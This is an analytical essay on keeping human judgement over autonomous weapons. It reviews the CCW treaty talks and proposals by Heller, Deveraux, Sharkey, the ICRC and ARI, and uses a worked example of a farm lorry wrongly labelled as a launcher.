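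For fire-and-forget weapons, the directive's definitions matter more than that phrase. It classes a homing missile as "semi-autonomous" if the crew's tactics make it likely to attack only what an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous ones don't need this special review. A weapon that searches a valley for launchers would normally need it, but the missile at the farm would not, even though the operator relied on software to select the lorry. The ordinary legal review of new weapons still applies, and the directive still requires operators to use appropriate care and obey the laws of war.

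### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) does the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists ways to achieve this, such as limiting how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. It also says states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

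That clause is weak because it uses "should" where other clauses use "must", and it specifies neither measures nor a way to tell whether they work. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

The clause also does not cover many of the people most exposed to automation bias. The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator's intervention. That bias could affect an officer who decides to activate such a weapon, or a supervisor who could switch it off. But the analyst who accepts the label "launcher" and the officer who approves a computer-generated list of names are using decision-support systems, which fall outside the definition.

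By August 2026 the draft contained some stricter requirements, including that weapons be predictable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed these but objected that the text no longer limited autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, and did not ban weapons that target people. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, but governments still disagreed about what they were accepting. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the words "control" and "judgment" create no new legal standard.

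The next step was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. In October a Peruvian ambassador proposed that states complete a "draft protocol" by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members settled for telling the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law is adequate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, puts more of the blame on Russia and quotes the mandate's instruction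 "to elaborate by consensus".

The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But under the consensus rule, a single objection can block the text. Even a binding protocol would not cover the attack on the farm if it kept the draft's definition, because a person selected the lorry.

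## Where control should sit: proposals and objections

States could agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons and still disagree about how much a person must decide in each attack and how late those decisions must come. Most writers on the subject accept that tired, frightened and hurried operators make mistakes. Some conclude that operators need more time, better information and a way to stop the weapon, others that people should make their decisions before the battle and leave the rest to the machine.

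### Heller's argument from human weakness

Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* makes a detailed legal case for deciding in advance. Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks calmly and acts accordingly, and that no such soldier exists. In one study Heller cites, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. In another, soldiers who had just spent 49 minutes on a mentally tiring task were 16% more likely to shoot when they shouldn't have.

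Heller next argues that human supervision doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor has the same weaknesses as a soldier, and may also trust the machine too much, trust it too little or stop paying attention. Faster weapons and swarms will make supervision even harder. The people who program and activate a weapon, by contrast, decide in "the cooler moments before combat begins".

Heller therefore wants to replace human control during the attack with "meaningful human certification", an idea from Cummings, who also ran the Tomahawk experiment. People would choose a lawful target or type of target before the fighting and make sure that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

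The premise about human weakness is sound, and the police experiments and the Vincennes inquiry support it. But evidence of human error does not show how often machines err. Heller predicts that machines will come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They may, especially in tasks that involve recognising objects. But certifying a weapon would require measuring its errors and soldiers' errors on similar targets in similar places.

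The premise about cooler moments is weaker. The planners who targeted the school in Minab weren't under fire. At the bombed sites that reporters visited in Iraq and Syria, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far ahead as in hurried ones, though the reporters visited few sites. One of Heller's examples of bias involves a commander rather than a frightened soldier. In this scenario, from the research institute RAND, an air commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof and sends a drone to destroy a Jeep that matches. Most cars in the area fit that description, and this one is carrying civilians. If a programmer had made the same description the weapon's target profile, every such Jeep in the search area would have become a target.

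Dynamic targeting also gives operators few chances to decide calmly, because a target such as a lorry may leave in two minutes. An army could decide earlier by sending a weapon to search, but the decision would rely on older information. At the rate used earlier, one arrival every twenty minutes, there is a 95% chance that somebody enters a target area within an hour of the decision. Heller's proposal would reduce hurried misjudgements but increase outdated ones, and it suits attacks on warships at sea much better than attacks on lorries near farms.

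### When every copy makes the same mistake

A weapon may make fewer mistakes than soldiers do but make them in a more dangerous pattern. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 100 farm lorries they examine, in any district. Suppose also that a weapon's software makes no mistakes in nineteen districts out of twenty, but in the twentieth, where farmers carry irrigation pipes, it mistakes every lorry for a launcher. On average, the weapon makes five mistakes per 100 lorries, so it would pass Heller's test. But an army that launched 100 of these weapons in the twentieth district could destroy 100 farm lorries before anyone noticed the fault.

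Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants Congress to regulate such weapons, gives an example of software that worked in one place but not another. The image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven system had learned mainly from footage of the Middle East. When US forces used it to monitor refugees in Ukraine, it was of little use until engineers added local images. An enemy could also look for such weaknesses. Researchers have stuck tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed-limit sign.

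People and machines differ only in degree, because soldiers also share mistakes through shared orders and training. The standing order that made the crew of the Vincennes treat unknown aircraft as enemies could have misled any crew. Engineers may also be able to correct a fault in every copy of a program, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. The danger therefore depends on how many weapons an army launches before anyone examines the results of the first few.

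Certification also wouldn't remove human weakness from the attack. Heller points out that autonomous weapons carry out rules that people have given them, so they don't decide anything. The ICRC likewise maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch. People still have to write the target profile, choose the area and launch the weapon, and a biased choice at that stage can affect every attack that follows.

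### Deveraux's proposal to judge the whole engagement

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) also places human judgement mainly before launch, but would regulate it more closely. Deveraux argues that the Pentagon should define "appropriate" judgement across the whole engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. In Deveraux's view, people are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it.

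The proposal has four parts. The first is certifying the people who use the weapon through training and testing, as the US Army does with soldiers who direct fire for other units. The second is authority. If a certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the commander's decision to launch would count as sufficient human judgement. Senior headquarters would keep authority over weapons sent deep into enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could launch less controversial ones.

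The third part is restrictions, with a checklist that would require staff to set flight paths, search areas and a limit on how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The fourth is accountability, with an investigation after each unintended attack and possibly a shared database of accidents, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation.

Deveraux is right that decisions before launch should have their own rules, and Ekelhof's account of control spread along a chain supports this. The accident database would also help, because public records of failed and aborted attacks are poor. But Deveraux defines the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. On that definition, a weapon that searches a village for an hour is as much under control as one that searches an empty harbour for a minute. The restrictions therefore have to distinguish these cases, and Deveraux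 would leave most of them to the commander.

In one of Deveraux's scenarios, autonomous weapons search enemy territory for rocket launchers by the distinctive look of a rocket pod, and for command posts by tents with strong radio emissions. The weapons could mistake irrigation pipes for a rocket pod, or a field hospital with tents and radios for a command post. Elsewhere, Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. That rule would have protected the farmer's lorry, but it could also rule out attacks on launchers mounted on lorries.

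Grounded Curiosity's short article *Operationalising human control* argues, contrary to Deveraux, that human input at earlier stages can't replace control over the weapon in use. The attack on the farm supports this objection, because the command post checked everything except the label "launcher".

### Sharkey's levels of control

Sharkey, who chairs a group of academics campaigning for arms control of robots, argues in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) that a person should deliberate about each target. Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control, which the table applies to the lorry.

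| Level | What might happen to the lorry | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An officer studies the lorry and deliberates before starting any attack. | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists several vehicles, and an officer chooses which to attack. | Acceptable only if the officer really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects the lorry, and an officer must approve the attack. | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects the lorry and attacks unless an officer objects in time. | Unacceptable |
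| 5 | A weapon selects the lorry and attacks without human involvement. | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 mainly because of automation bias, citing Cummings's research on the Tomahawk. Cummings's published experiment with Guerlain supports this argument only weakly, because it couldn't show that the wrong ranking caused the extra mistakes, and its students chose among three missiles, which is closer to level 2. Sharkey also attributes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to the short time for a veto, as at level 4, although in some of them the system required a person to confirm the shot.

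The levels also don't measure deliberation, which is Sharkey's main concern. An officer at level 3 who spends an hour examining one proposed target may think harder than an officer at level 2 who has forty targets and twenty seconds for each. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt Sharkey's levels into a more flexible scheme of "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks would determine which level the law requires. Such rules could let a ship's crew use level 4 against incoming missiles but require level 1 for an attack on a lorry beside a farmhouse.

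Sharkey adds that an operator must be able to notice changes since the attack was planned and to suspend or abort it quickly. If that condition applied to each weapon after launch, it would rule out ordinary artillery shells and every pure fire-and-forget missile, even one fired at a target the operator had studied for an hour. The condition makes more sense as a reason to prefer weapons with an abort window when civilians are nearby than as a rule for every attack.

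### Limits on area, time and targets

The ICRC wants rules for the autonomous weapon itself as well as for what its operator must think. Besides the limits on target types, it would limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. It would allow such weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, as far as feasible, and a weapon that didn't allow this would have to destroy or disable itself. Bode and Watts also favour limits on area, duration, targets and use near civilians.

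Limits like these reduce risk even if the operator judges no better. Suppose *d* civilian vehicles that resemble the target enter each square kilometre per hour, the weapon searches an area *A* for a time *T*, and it mistakes a proportion *m* of the lookalikes for the target. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − e^(−*dATm*).

If one civilian vehicle that resembles a target enters every five square kilometres each hour (*d* = 0.2), and the weapon has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a target, then a weapon that searches one square kilometre for six minutes has a 0.04% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could search about 160 square kilometres. If it searched that area for half an hour at the same rates, the chance would be 27%. Halving the area, the time or the recognition error would reduce the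 chance to 15%.

Searching a smaller area means missing more targets. If a launcher could be anywhere in those 160 square kilometres, searching only half the area halves the chance of finding it. Deveraux objects that allowing attacks only on easily recognised military objects would make the weapons less useful, and prefers limits tailored to each mission. A ban on use near civilians would rule the weapons out of most fighting in towns.

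States have accepted such disadvantages before. The ICRC notes that the treaty against cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each is designed to find and attack a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The ICRC also says that armies already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or behind barriers. With landmines, however, states found that restrictions didn't protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they agreed a treaty banning mines that target people.

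The limits still depend on somebody correctly judging that an area is empty. In Iraq and Syria, crews often failed to detect families indoors. The ICRC's rules also would not cover a missile that only locks on to a lorry that a person has chosen, although the same reasoning supports a shorter flight and a smaller warhead.

### Six remedies for the people in the chain

Most of the remaining proposals try to help people judge better or give them a later chance to intervene.

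| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Military cost | Tested on weapon operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum decision time | Approval without thought | Slower attacks, and some targets escape | No |
| Own judgement first | Copying a wrong label | Extra time, and perhaps another analyst | Not as a remedy |
| Explanations | Trusting software too much or too little | Time to read them | In simulations, with military personnel |
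| Training | Poor understanding and some biases | Time, and fewer qualified crews | In simulations, with mixed results |
| Abort link | Changes and discoveries after launch | A signal that enemies can jam | In combat, but without published success rates |
| Lower tempo | Overload and pressure for results | Fewer attacks, or more staff | Not in combat |

### The five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, because some have only milliseconds to react.

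The number comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that drivers with less than about three seconds can't build even minimal situational awareness, and that they gain little from having more than seven. ARI calls these studies a close civilian analogue, given how little research there is on weapons.

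The analogy is loose because a driver has to see where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, while an operator may also have to work out whether a lorry is a launcher. In Berman's model, whose figures are also only illustrative, the expert is right 61% of the time after five seconds, compared with 50% for guessing. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, people with 12 seconds still used an aid's advice less accurately than they did with more time.

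ARI bases its upper limit on research on telling friend from foe, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Those delays made the information older, so the finding is better evidence that outdated information causes mistakes than that extra time to think does. A mandatory pause could cause the same problem if the operator spends it looking at a still image.

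ARI also undermines its case for a five-second minimum. It argues that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, too little for human control to mean anything, though the British inquiry put the decision time at about a minute. If ten seconds is too short, five can't be enough. ARI accepts that five seconds might not have saved the Tornado and calls time necessary but not sufficient. Its better argument is that a minimum makes human approval the default and forces commanders to justify removing that approval.

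The other Patriot shootdown of 2003 gives the idea more support. According to ARI, the Army had by then put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. The officer in charge ordered the launchers readied, apparently not knowing or forgetting that this would start an automatic engagement. A visible five-second countdown might have let someone cancel the engagement.

However, the rule might change very little where people already approve attacks. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza are four times as long as it requires. At the farm, six and a half minutes passed between the software's label and the missile's release. The waiver is another weakness, because commanders are most likely to use it when they are in a hurry.

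### Why a delay doesn't help after launch

Suppose the missile operator at the farm had to wait another five seconds before firing. The missile would leave at 14:08:35 instead of 14:08:30 and hit at 14:09:07 instead of 14:09:02. The driver would still pull off the cover at 14:08:41, and the operator would react at 14:08:49. The missile would then have eighteen seconds left to fly, and it would still kill the driver.

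The delay moves the forty-second period when the operator can't respond to a change, but doesn't shorten it. So at the earlier arrival rate, the chance that somebody enters the area during that period stays at 3.3%.

Releasing the missile nineteen seconds later would have saved this driver, but only because he happened to uncover the pipes when he did. Somebody else could walk into the yard just after the later release. Only a shorter flight, faster video, a quicker reaction or a way to stop the missile would shorten the dangerous period.

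### Judging before seeing the label

An interface could ask the analyst to identify the vehicle in the video before showing the software's label, "launcher". Heller cites the best evidence that order matters to weapon operators, which comes from experiments with Patriot crews. Operators watched aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of whether they were friendly or hostile. They made different decisions when the same information came in a different order, and they relied more on misleading information when it came early. Seeing the software's label first could affect an analyst in the same way.

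The experiments didn't test an interface that requires users to give their own judgement before seeing advice. Rieger and Manzey's luggage study comes closer. It found that advice protected people's accuracy under time pressure only when it came after their own inspection, but its participants weren't weapon operators.

Having people answer before they see the software's advice could also make them keep their own wrong answers. The West Point cadets who did this resisted most wrong advice but may also have rejected about half of the useful corrections. When an analyst and the software disagree, an army might send the case to a second person instead of asking the analyst to reconsider. That would take time, and the second person would need to watch the video without knowing either answer.

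### Explanations and training

Explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to a targeting system's advice, but that doesn't show that explanations would stop operators from following wrong advice. The feasibility of explanations is also disputed. Deveraux calls the Pentagon's requirement that autonomous weapons be explainable "ambitious", given how machine learning works, and expects it to need exceptions or to be replaced by checks after the event. Deveraux also quotes Anthony Pfaff, director of the institute that published the monograph, as saying that explainability may matter more than accuracy because it lets commanders assess risks and adapt as conditions change.

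Explanations may be most useful before the battle, when people have time to read them. ARI wants the Pentagon to require, for each AI system, a document that lists gaps in its training data, known failures and places where nobody should use it. It could warn, for example, that nobody had tested the software on farm vehicles. A commander could then demand a second check of every lorry in that valley, and the operator wouldn't need to read anything in the last forty seconds.

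Heller is pessimistic about training. A review for the US Army found that techniques such as considering the opposite of one's decision take time that soldiers may not have. Canadian military researchers found that warning people about biases didn't help consistently, and that lessons in statistics had helped mainly on simple tasks. In a US study of naval air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees when judging threats in a realistic simulation.

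However, that study compared experience levels and didn't test a course designed to prevent particular errors. A short lesson of that kind did reduce one type of error among Skitka's students, so Heller's conclusion that nothing can substantially reduce these biases is too strong. But nobody has shown that a course produces lasting improvement in people who launch weapons.

Deveraux's certification has the narrower aim of ensuring that operators know what their weapon will do. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers needed that knowledge. Certification would have helped the operator at the farm less, since someone could have understood the missile perfectly and still believed the label. An army that allows only certified crews to launch will also have fewer crews to replace those it loses.

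### Abort links

An abort link can help people respond to changes after launch and to earlier mistakes noticed too late to prevent the release. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues from existing law that people must, at a minimum, be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations in an attack. The ICRC adds that the duty of precaution may sometimes require choosing an autonomous weapon that the user can deactivate quickly over one without that capability.

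Brimstone and the Switchblade show that such links are practical, but they don't show how often the links save anyone. Suppose the link works in half of all attacks, and operators with a working link notice new arrivals and react in time in 60% of cases. The link then prevents 30% of the harm to people who arrive after launch. At the farm's rate of arrival, the chance that somebody arrives during a 32-second flight and the missile still hits falls from 2.6% to 1.8%.

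Designers must also decide what the weapon does when it loses its link. Jamming removes the operator's control if the weapon continues, and protects the target if it aborts. According to Deveraux, current Pentagon policy requires an autonomous weapon that can't complete its mission within its settings to get new instructions from a person or else destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux considers this a burden for units with poor communications, which have the most reason to want autonomous weapons.

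A weapon that aborts when it loses its link is easier to justify against a parked lorry near houses than against a missile battery that is about to fire, because people may also die if the attack on the battery fails. A commander could choose before launch whether the weapon should abort, much as British crews chose between Brimstone's laser and radar modes, but would not know whether the link would hold.

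### Lower tempo

Lower tempo means giving each person fewer targets or weapons to handle at once. Grounded Curiosity's article suggests that armies may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. Heller considers this unrealistic, expecting machines to make combat too fast for people to control.

Heller's prediction is most convincing for defence against missiles, where the speed of the enemy's weapon sets the pace. It doesn't fit attacks on a list of fixed targets, where commanders choose the pace. A hunt for mobile launchers falls between the two, because the launcher's crew determines how long it stays in place, but the attacker decides how many launchers one operator must follow.

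An army can spend longer reviewing each target without making fewer attacks. Examining a hundred proposed targets a day for twenty minutes each takes about 33 hours of work, or five analysts on eight-hour shifts. The analysts would cost little compared with a hundred missiles. They would also need new information, since extra time alone didn't help the crews in Kabul.
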